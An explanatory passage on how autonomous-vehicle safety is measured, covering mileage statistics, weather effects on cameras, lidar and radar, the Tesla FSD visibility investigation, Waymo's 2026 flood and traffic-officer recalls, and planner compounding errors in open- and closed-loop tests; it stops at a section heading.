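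Estimating a rate takes more miles than bounding it because it requires enough events to count. A count of x events varies by chance by about √x, so its relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20% takes 96 events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles of driving.

To prove an improvement, the fleet has to separate two rates that may be close together. If H is the human rate and the car is better by a fraction A, the formula that Kalra and Paddock use comes to

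n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H)

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because A is squared, small improvements take many more miles to prove than large ones. A 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles, and a 5% reduction takes 215 billion. Improvements in common events also take far fewer miles to prove. Waymo could show a reduction in injury crashes fairly early because the reduction was large and people have such crashes often.

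This last formula becomes unreliable when there are very few events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the multi-billion-mile estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo because all three use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. It proposes a separate method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275 million figure does not depend on that approximation.

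In 2016 Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles, and 275 million looked out of reach. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that many, but the company says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes on their own. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not drive enough miles to prove safety before release, has held up, since Waymo drove its miles while carrying passengers. The 275 million figure also treats all American driving as a single condition. To repeat the test for a condition that makes up 1% of the driving, a fleet would have to cover 27.5 billion miles in total.

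### A condition that makes up 1% of the miles

What follows is arithmetic on Waymo's published totals. The 1% share is an assumption, and so is the clean record.

Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 1% of the 271.3 million miles, or 2.7 million miles, and that no crashes with a serious injury or death happened in it. The upper limit on the rate of these crashes in heavy rain is then 3/2.7, or about 1.1 per million miles. The human benchmark, over all conditions, is 0.21 per million miles, so the rate in heavy rain could still be about five times the human benchmark.

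Having no serious crashes in 2.7 million miles in a new condition is weak evidence that the cars are as safe there as human drivers. At exactly the human rate, they would average 0.57 serious crashes over that distance and have a 57% chance of having none. At twice the human rate, they would still have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Bringing the upper limit on their crash rate down to the human rate, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, would take about 14 million miles in the condition without a serious crash. If the condition stays at 1% of their driving, that means 1.4 billion miles overall.

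The next question is how much a bad result in this condition could hurt the overall record. Take the worst rate that the data allow, 1.1, and Waymo's overall rate of about 0.01 everywhere else. If the condition makes up a share s of the miles, the fleet's rate equals the human benchmark when

1.1s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.21

which gives s ≈ 0.18. At 1% of the miles, even the worst case barely changes the average. At about 18%, it could cancel the whole advantage in serious crashes. A city with a long winter could plausibly have snow or ice on that share of its miles. This is a limit on what the data can exclude, and the car's real rate could be far below it.

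The calculation holds the human rate at 0.21, but human drivers also do better or worse as conditions change. If their serious-crash rate in the condition is double the average, the car needs only 7 million clean miles to show it matches them, and the break-even share rises to about 23%. If people slow down enough to halve their serious crashes per mile, the car needs about 29 million. Human rates also vary between cities. Waymo's injury rate is 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human benchmark more than triples, so most of the difference in Waymo's advantage between the two cities comes from the human drivers. There is no comparable human figure for weather.

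More common crashes provide much more evidence from the same number of miles. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, we would expect about 10 in 2.7 million miles. At Waymo's own rate, we would expect about 2. If there were exactly 2, the upper limit on the rate would be 6.3/2.7, or about 2.3 per million miles, well below the human benchmark. So a condition that makes up just 1% of the driving could already yield a meaningful result for injuries, but outsiders lack the breakdown of miles by condition. Injury crashes are also an imperfect guide to serious ones, because a condition such as a fast road could make crashes worse without changing their number.

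### Software updates, single storms and convenient cells

The 3/n bound assumes a single, unchanged car that faces independent risks on every mile. Real fleets violate these assumptions, which usually makes the result look stronger than it is.

Operators update their software while they accumulate miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. If ten versions had each driven an equal share of the 2.7 million miles, the latest would have 270,000, and its upper limit would be 11 per million miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, as other vehicle-safety research often does, and explains that splitting them would weaken the statistics. Combining them is reasonable for describing past performance, but it works as a forecast only if no update has made the car worse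 in the condition, an engineering claim that the pooled miles cannot test.

Independence is a bigger problem for weather than for ordinary traffic, because bad weather arrives in storms. Suppose the 2.7 million miles came from 30 storms. If the car has a flaw that appears only in a certain kind of storm, such as one with wet snow that sticks to the sensors, then hundreds of cars driving through the same harmless storm repeat one test hundreds of times. Counting storms instead of miles, the same rule gives an upper limit of 3/30, meaning that up to one storm in ten could expose the flaw. This claim is far weaker than the one based on miles, and probably fairer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model dependence between tests with two unknowns, the usual failure probability and the chance that a failure directly follows another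 failure.

An analyst who draws the cells after seeing the crashes can also get almost any answer. If the one serious crash in the rain happened at 9 millimetres an hour, a cell that starts at 10 contains no serious crashes. Even if the car were exactly as dangerous as a human driver in each of 100 cells of 2.7 million miles, about 57 cells would show no serious crashes, and a company could truthfully list them as conditions with a perfect record. The remedy is to set the cells, the outcome and the required mileage in advance. Waymo says that it publishes its benchmarks and intended analyses beforehand and runs each comparison after a power calculation indicates that it could detect a difference. A regulator could ask for the same for each cell.

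### Starting from a belief about the car

The bound of 3/n leaves out everything known about the car before testing. Bayesian methods let the assessor include that knowledge. They start from a prior, a statement of how probable each crash rate is before testing, and update it with the miles driven. A strong prior can greatly reduce the mileage needed, but somebody has to justify it.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) rework the RAND problem by asking the assessor for one main belief, which is how confident they are that the car already meets its design goal, in this case a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Many priors fit that belief. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so that the assessor does not accidentally introduce optimism.

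In this worst case, a car with a clean record either meets its goal or is very slightly worse than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets its goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence. That means multiplying the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

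For the 1% condition, the same formula gives about 3.6 million clean miles for an assessor with 90% prior confidence and about 25 million for one with 10%. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the same 2.7 million miles are nearly enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simulation, or from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In a new condition, that evidence has to concern the condition itself, because a backup that reliably stops the car gives less reassurance on an icy road.

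A strong prior also helps less after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate the miles needed, after one death, to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Their method requires 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion.

They also consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in City A, whose developer wants to use that record in City B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in A, because the assessor had a strong belief about the design goal in A but has only the weaker comparison to rely on in B. The number of miles needed therefore depends almost entirely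 on how similar the assessor judges the two cities to be. Confidence of 99% might be defensible for two cities in the Arizona desert, but it would be hard to justify for a first winter in Minneapolis.

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tries to replace that judgement with a measurement. The model compares cities by their road networks, population, land use and human crash history. To estimate the crash rate in a new city, it gives more weight to data from similar cities where the cars already operate. Jang fitted the model to 648 reported Waymo crashes, including minor ones, over an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, then forecast the rates in three cities before any local driving. The 95% intervals were 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston and 0.05 to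 11.3 for Miami.

The widths of these intervals are more informative than the medians, which are all close to 1 even though the four deployed areas had between 2.9 and 10.2 crashes per million miles. This is probably because the forecasts leave out the effect of the software version, which in the fitted model raises the rate of the most common version about sixfold. In a test that hid each deployed area in turn, borrowing by similarity did no better than treating all the areas as interchangeable. Jang estimates that about twelve deployed cities would be needed to show whether the similarity measure helps.

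### Counting near misses

Another way to need fewer miles is to count events more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking or a gap that closes to less than a second. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) simulated other cars changing lanes in front of an automated one. It found that estimating the rate of conflicts would take about 45,300 miles of driving, compared with 47.1 million for crashes. Its method cut the crash figure to about 4,000 simulated miles by simulating dangerous lane changes far more often than they occur, then giving those results less weight to compensate. This is a deliberate use of importance weighting, and it has the same weakness as before because it can only reweight situations that the simulation contains.

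Near misses predict crashes only if a steady fraction of them end in crashes, and a new condition is likely to change that fraction. Suppose that on dry roads one near miss in 1,000 ends in a crash. On ice, the car drives cautiously and has half as many near misses per mile, but one in 200 ends in a crash because braking works poorly. The car then crashes 2.5 times as often per mile as on dry roads, even though it has fewer near misses. To use near misses in a new condition, an assessor therefore needs data from some crashes there, or a good physical model of them, to check what fraction of near misses end in a crash.

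Near misses can also be hard to identify. If the car brakes and there is no collision, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and that the result depends on the model they use. They also show that if a safety monitor's log records only that the monitor failed, without separating false alarms from missed hazards, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

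Disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over from the system, are the best-known measure of this sort. California has collected reports of them from companies for years. A falling rate may mean that the software has improved, but it may also mean that the routes have become easier or that the drivers have learned to wait longer before stepping in. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that data a company files to satisfy a reporting rule can support a comparison between systems only under conditions that someone has to state and check.

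## Testing perception in rain, fog, snow, darkness and floods

Ordinary driving produces too few crashes to judge how safe a car is in fog or snow, so developers also test its parts, beginning with perception. But detecting a hazard isn't always enough. In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected deep water ahead and slowed down, but still drove into it.

### What each condition does to the sensors

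Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, many times the wavelength of visible light or lidar's infrared, and they scatter both. Most car radar works at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of nearly 4 millimetres, and waves that long pass through fog with hardly any loss. Raindrops are a few millimetres wide, close to the radar's wavelength, so a downpour somewhat reduces the radar's range.

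| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain and spray | Drops blur the lens; wet roads mirror lights | False points from drops near the car; wet asphalt deflects the beam | Some loss of range |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Range falls sharply; the fog itself returns light | Almost no effect |
| Snow | Low contrast; hidden lane markings | False points from flakes; snowbanks change familiar shapes | Little effect from dry flakes; wet snow on the cover can block it |
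| Darkness | Noise and motion blur beyond the headlights | No effect | No effect |
| Low sun, oncoming headlights | Washed-out patches with no detail | Slight loss of range in sunlight | No effect |
| Dirt, salt or ice on the sensor | Blocked view | Blocked beam | Weaker signal under a thick or wet layer |
| Standing water | Looks like a wet road or a mirror | Beam glances away and leaves a gap | Much of the signal glances away |

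In fog, an object seen from a distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β measures the thickness of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 5% remains, so β ≈ 3/V. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 41% of their contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 17%. A lidar pulse has to travel out and back, so fog reduces its return to e^(−2βd), which is 17% at 30 metres and 3% at 60, on top of the usual weakening with distance. But lidar times its pulses, so it can often distinguish a person's echo from the earlier glow of nearby fog.

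This matters more at higher speeds. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly on a dry road needs about 20 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 65 metres from 60 mph. In this fog, the sensors still get a fair signal at 20 metres but very little at 65.

Snow also makes it harder for a self-driving car to locate itself. Even with an exact map, the car finds its position partly by matching kerbs, walls and markings, and a snowbank covers some of these and adds new shapes. When snow buries the markings, human drivers often follow the tyre tracks of the cars ahead, so a self-driving car that kept strictly to its mapped lane could be out of line with the other traffic.

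Flooded roads are hard for a different reason, which is that none of these sensors measures the water's depth. Depth matters because a foot of fast-moving water can carry away most cars. In principle the software could work out the depth by comparing the edge of the water with the road heights on its map, but only if those heights are accurate and the flood has not washed out the road underneath.

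### Sensors that fail together

Combining cameras, lidar and radar helps a great deal because they have different weaknesses. Suppose that in heavy rain a camera misses 10% of pedestrians, lidar 10% and radar 20%. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2% of the time.

Bad weather makes the sensors more likely to fail together. If spray from a lorry defeats all three in just 1% of scenes, the combined miss rate rises sixfold, to about 1.2%. Improving each sensor in ordinary rain could not bring that figure below 1%, because the spray would still defeat all three. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the sensors fail together, which separate scores for each sensor don't measure.

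One sensor also cannot fully replace another. Radar may detect a person in fog, but its resolution is low, so a stationary pedestrian can be hard to tell from a manhole cover or a signpost. If the car brakes for every uncertain radar return, it will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and cars behind may hit it. Waiting for the camera to confirm each return would avoid this, but the car would then lose the benefit of radar in the weather where it needs radar most.

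### The argument over cameras alone

Unlike most of its rivals, Tesla relies on cameras alone. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that the company is betting that a camera-only system will lower costs and make large fleets affordable. Roads are also designed for people who drive by sight alone, with signs, signals and brake lights that all use visible light. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors can reduce safety because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

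The cost argument against lidar and radar has weakened as both have become cheaper. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted in *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), estimates that Waymo's sixth-generation system costs about half as much as the fifth, and that the new Ojai taxi costs the company $60,000 to $70,000 complete, compared with $140,000 to $150,000 for its Jaguars. The comparison between cameras and human eyes is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people crash in fog and glare too. Disagreement between different kinds of sensor can reveal errors, and a car with only cameras has no second kind of measurement to check them against.

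The best public evidence on this point comes from a federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system whose driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then, investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes their findings.

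Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates, so that the car can warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes they found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

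Tesla started work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has since said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks for the tests behind that claim. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which is the comparison outsiders would need. The agency also requests information about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

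A crash rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without the miles driven with FSD on, which NHTSA has requested. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The letter leaves out conditions that a car can overcome with its own wipers or headlights, such as ordinary rain or darkness. The findings are therefore evidence of how a camera-only system can fail, but not of how often it does. They also concern a car with a driver to warn, whereas a driverless car would have to act on the warning itself. The investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), was still open in the autumn.

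### How engineers test perception

The most direct test replays sensor recordings from bad weather and compares the software's output with human labels. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and an infrared camera. They trained their detector on clear-weather data and then tested it in fog and snow, which resembles a car meeting a condition for the first time. Such recordings capture the complications of real weather, but dense fog is rare, and human labellers can't mark pedestrians they can't see.

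Engineers get round the shortage by adding computed fog, snow or blur to clear recordings, which lets them compare the same scene with and without each effect. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied 27 kinds of corruption to three driving datasets and tested 24 detectors. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. This supports using several sensors, but artificial fog contains only the effects its makers thought to include, and real fog affects camera and lidar together in ways that separate formulas for each sensor may not reproduce.

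Weather chambers produce physical fog or rain at a controlled density. Bijelic and colleagues recorded 1,500 of their samples in one. Engineers know which objects are in the chamber and how dense the fog or rain is, so they can measure the distance at which detection fails. But chambers are short, cars are not driven through them at 60 mph, and the droplets may differ in size from natural ones.

Track tests measure the car's response as well as its perception. In 2021 the American Automobile Association sprayed water onto the windscreens of cars with automatic emergency braking and drove them towards a stationary target. The cars hit the target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The water fell only on the windscreen, so the test did not reproduce a slippery road or rain between the car and the target.

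David Kidd, one of the three researchers behind the IIHS crash count, describes a more recent track test, done at night, in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Three cars approached a dummy crossing the road, and the dummy's clothing and the street lighting changed from run to run. A Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run, while a Honda hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda also had trouble with reflective strips like those roadworkers wear, which make a person easier for human drivers to see.

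All the cars in these two track tests had driver-assistance systems with far fewer sensors than a Waymo taxi, so the percentages don't carry over to driverless cars. The size of the differences between makes does carry over, and buyers could not have guessed those differences from the feature's name. Neither Waymo's crash record nor its published accounts of its sensors include a comparable table of detection rates by weather.

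The last kind of test is driving on public roads with a specialist at the wheel. The weather, the traffic and the dirt on the sensors are real, but the specialist's interventions make the results hard to interpret. Disengagement counts are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Why a better detector can still miss the pedestrian

Detection scores usually count objects in single frames, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a car appears in many frames. Safety depends on how the detector's misses are spread across those frames.

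A detector that misses fewer pedestrians per frame can be more dangerous if it keeps missing the same ones. Suppose one detector misses 5% of pedestrians in each frame, at random, and another misses 3%. Both process ten frames a second, and each pedestrian is in view for two seconds before the car has to brake. The first detector will almost certainly detect everyone, because the chance of missing a given person in all of the first five frames is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But if the second detector's misses all fall on the same people, perhaps those holding umbrellas at dusk, it never detects 3% of pedestrians, and a car that relied on it would not brake for them.

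Real detectors fall between these extremes, but errors in bad weather tend to resemble the second case. Rain on a lens covers the same part of the picture from one frame to the next, and a dark coat stays dark. Kidd's reflective strips also had their effect in run after run. A test should therefore report how many people the system failed to see in time to stop, and in what conditions, as well as the share of frames it got right.

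Crash data from ordinary cars show a similar pattern. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, found that cars with automatic braking that detects pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no detectable reduction on dark roads without street lights.

### An early comparison by light and weather

Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) is the best-known comparison of automated and human crashes by condition. It compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that were otherwise similar. The odds of a crash were lower for automated driving in most situations, including rain, but they were 5.25 times as high as for human driving at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times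 as high in turns.

The study compares crashes only with other crashes and lacks data on how far the vehicles drove in each condition, so the first figure can't support the claim, common in news reports, that self-driving cars are five times as likely to crash at dusk. Suppose people do 5% of their driving at dawn and dusk, a test fleet does 20% of its driving then, and each group crashes at the same rate per mile in half-light as at other times. The odds that a crash falls at dawn or dusk are 20 to 80 for the fleet and 5 to 95 for people. The odds ratio is 4.75, even though the light makes no difference to either. Matching crashes on other features doesn't remove this problem, because the mileage is still unknown.

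The data also came from an early period, when many of the automated cars were prototypes with test drivers on board. They have the usual mismatch in how minor collisions are reported for automated and human-driven cars. The figure of 5.25 is imprecise because few of the crashes happened at dawn or dusk.

Later evidence on turning, from Waymo's record at intersections and Jang's comparison of crash types, points the other way from the 2024 result. Low sun does blind cameras, so it is physically plausible that self-driving cars do worse at dawn and dusk. But the risk at dawn, at dusk and in rain still can't be judged well without Waymo's miles broken down by light and weather, and the 2024 result is best treated as a reason to ask for that breakdown.

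### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport had one of its wettest April days on record, with 4.42 inches of rain. Two flash flood warnings were in effect, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form that Waymo submitted, the car then "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The water carried it away, and workers later spent most of a day retrieving it from the trail along Salado Creek, as Government Technology reported. Nobody was hurt. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier the same month.

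Waymo says that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable, so perception had at least partly worked. The filing gives no cause. The software may have classified the water as shallow enough to drive through, rated a sudden stop on a fast road as the greater danger, or lacked a suitable response to an uncertain hazard. These faults would need different repairs, and a detection score would not have revealed the last two.

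The word "potentially" matters because the car had to act on a probability. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A car that follows this rule will stop for many puddles. More caution means fewer cars lost in floods but more stopped in the road for no good reason, and reducing both requires better knowledge of the water's depth.

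On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive, using weather-related limits and map changes to make them less likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This first response did not address the underlying problem. The recall covered all 3,791 automated driving systems in Waymo's driverless fleet. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

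### More floods after the recall

The interim limits had been in place for a month when a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded street and stayed there for about an hour. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that one of its videographers got stuck three times in another Waymo, and that her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

The recall filing describes the fix as a set of limits on where and when the cars drive, not the software patch that The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* said had failed. Such limits work only if the operator knows that a flood is coming. Officials had issued warnings in San Antonio, but Waymo said the Atlanta roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. Quartz (2026) notes that the company uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet. The limits were also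 aimed at faster roads, so the map changes may not have covered the Atlanta street if its speed limit was low.

Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and four Texas cities (Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the total at six. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reported that the Texas pause was a precaution based on the forecast.

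Waymo resumed service for San Antonio riders in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes faster weather alerts and software that detects floodwater better and adjusts the route. In October, Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). It is unclear whether the alert and software changes are the final remedy that NHTSA asked for, and the public has no test results to judge them by.

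In the next storm, on 18 November, a Waymo made the opposite mistake. Water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Another Waymo stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. One car idled in the road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

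Stopping short of the water was progress in one sense, because it is much safer than driving in. But the car obstructed traffic during an emergency, when a good human driver would have turned round or used the open lane. The cars in San Antonio and San Francisco both detected that something was wrong, but neither found a good way out of the situation.

### Driving in a storm and sitting it out

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 am that day, after cars had got stuck, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later, with more heavy rain and coastal flooding forecast, it stopped earlier, at 4 am, and gave no date for resuming. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

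That is sensible, and many people would be safer if they did the same, but it doesn't show that the system can drive well in a storm. A year earlier, Waymo had listed rain among the conditions that its system "successfully navigates". Both statements can be true, because "rain" covers both ordinary rain and a flooding downpour, and the company decides where one ends and the other begins.

When Waymo pauses service for a storm, its crash record excludes that storm, but the human benchmark still includes it. The pause also provides no evidence of how well the cars drive in such weather, and it leads some would-be riders to travel in cars with human drivers. A fair account of bad-weather performance would report the hours of service lost to weather alongside the crash rate. If those hours fell from one winter to the next and the crash rate stayed low, that would be good evidence that the cars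 had learned to drive in worse conditions.

### Driverless service in snow

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026. It has 60 cars covering 50 square miles there, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Police had responded to four minor crashes involving the cars, none of them Waymo's fault. Those crashes are almost no evidence of how the cars handle snow, because the service had not yet been through a winter. In late November the Los Angeles Times reported that the company was still testing its cars in winter conditions.

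The hardest tests are in Fairbanks, Alaska, where drivers face ice fog, long darkness, snowbanks and markings hidden under ice. Waymo is testing two models there with a specialist at the wheel, according to *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026), a RedState opinion column sceptical of the idea. In Detroit, Waymo has begun driving with nobody at the wheel. Its first passengers there will be its own employees, and it has set no date for a public service. Tesla is also bringing its robotaxi technology to Detroit. If both companies publish their miles, it may eventually be possible to compare Tesla's cameras alone with Waymo's cameras, lidar and radar in the same snow.

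Even a successful winter in Denver would prove little about serious crashes. If each of the 60 cars drove 150 miles a day and snow affected 30 days of the winter, the fleet would cover 270,000 snowy miles. It would need about 14 million such miles without a serious crash, or some 50 winters, to bring the upper limit on its serious-crash rate down to the human benchmark. For injury crashes, it would need about 800,000 miles without one, or three winters. A larger fleet would reach these totals sooner. Until then, most of the evidence about snow will come from tests, and Waymo decides which results to publish.

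## Testing the planner in situations it has not met

A car can detect a hazard or read a signal correctly and still make the wrong decision. On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo taxi to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news item relaying Waymo's filing with NHTSA, passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

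Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the fault, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

These accounts don't give the cause. The software may have dropped the officer from its model of the scene once no sensor could detect anyone there. It may also have kept the officer but treated the order as finished, or given the order less weight than the fact that the junction looked empty. A human driver would normally stay put, because an order stands until the officer changes it and officers can often see traffic that the driver can't.

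Other Waymo recalls involved similar decisions. Some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Others drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. Engineers have to run the planner in such situations to find out whether it prioritises the wrong thing.

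### How a small error grows

Planners that learn by imitating good drivers get little training in recovering from mistakes, so one error can lead to another.

Suppose a planner makes T decisions on a drive, and in familiar situations it gets each one wrong with a small probability ε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into a situation unlike the training data, and every later decision is wrong as well. A mistake at the first decision then spoils T decisions, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad decisions is about

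ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

Suppose engineers also train the planner on the situations its own mistakes lead to, so that it recovers within k decisions. Each mistake then results in at most k bad decisions, so the total is about εkT, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square.

Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second, with one mistake in every 10,000 decisions and a recovery time of one second. In the worst case, it makes an average of 0.5 bad decisions over ten seconds without corrective training, and 0.1 with it. Over a minute, the averages are 18 and 0.6.

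*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 1988 paper on ALVINN, an early neural network for steering, and credits Ross, Gordon and Bagnell with formalising it in 2011. The 2011 paper's remedy, known as DAgger, is to let the planner drive, ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. This works poorly with recorded driving, because the expert is no longer there to ask. Developers instead shift the car's position in a recording and train the planner to return to the path, or use reinforcement learning, in which the planner practises in a simulator and earns a reward for safe progress.

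The squared growth is an upper limit, and errors usually build up more slowly in real driving. A car ten centimetres off its path is still in a situation similar to those in the planner's training data, and a stop at a red light keeps earlier errors from building up further. But errors can build up faster in new conditions. Ice pushes a car off its path more often, and a planner trained on dry roads has few examples of how to return to the path on ice.

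### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recording of a human driving and measure how far the planner's path is from the driver's at each moment. The car follows the recorded route whatever path the planner chooses. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions, so each new decision starts from the situation the earlier ones produced.

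Open-loop scores do not measure how errors accumulate. A planner might end each second of driving ten centimetres too far to the left. An open-loop test would record a ten-centimetre error every second, which looks excellent. In a closed loop, if nothing corrected the error, the car would be a metre off after ten seconds and might be in the next lane.

These scores can also reward a bad habit. A car waiting at a red light in one recorded frame is nearly always still waiting in the next, so a planner that has learned "if stationary, stay stationary" is right almost every time. In a closed loop, that planner would never move off. A planner that safely passed a parked van would also get a poor score if the human driver had waited behind it.

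The results of closed-loop tests depend on how the simulator simulates other traffic. It can replay recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the car, or control the other vehicles with a simple model, which reacts differently from people. Canevaro's team tested paths driven by humans in both kinds of simulation. The paths caused no collisions with replayed traffic, but they caused collisions in 22% of scenarios when a model controlled the other vehicles.

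A less obvious problem is that a recording made from a car leaves out anyone the car's sensors couldn't detect. If a simulated car takes a different path, it may drive through a space where a cyclist really was, and the simulation would show no collision. Canevaro and colleagues use drone recordings to avoid this.

### Changing one thing on a familiar route

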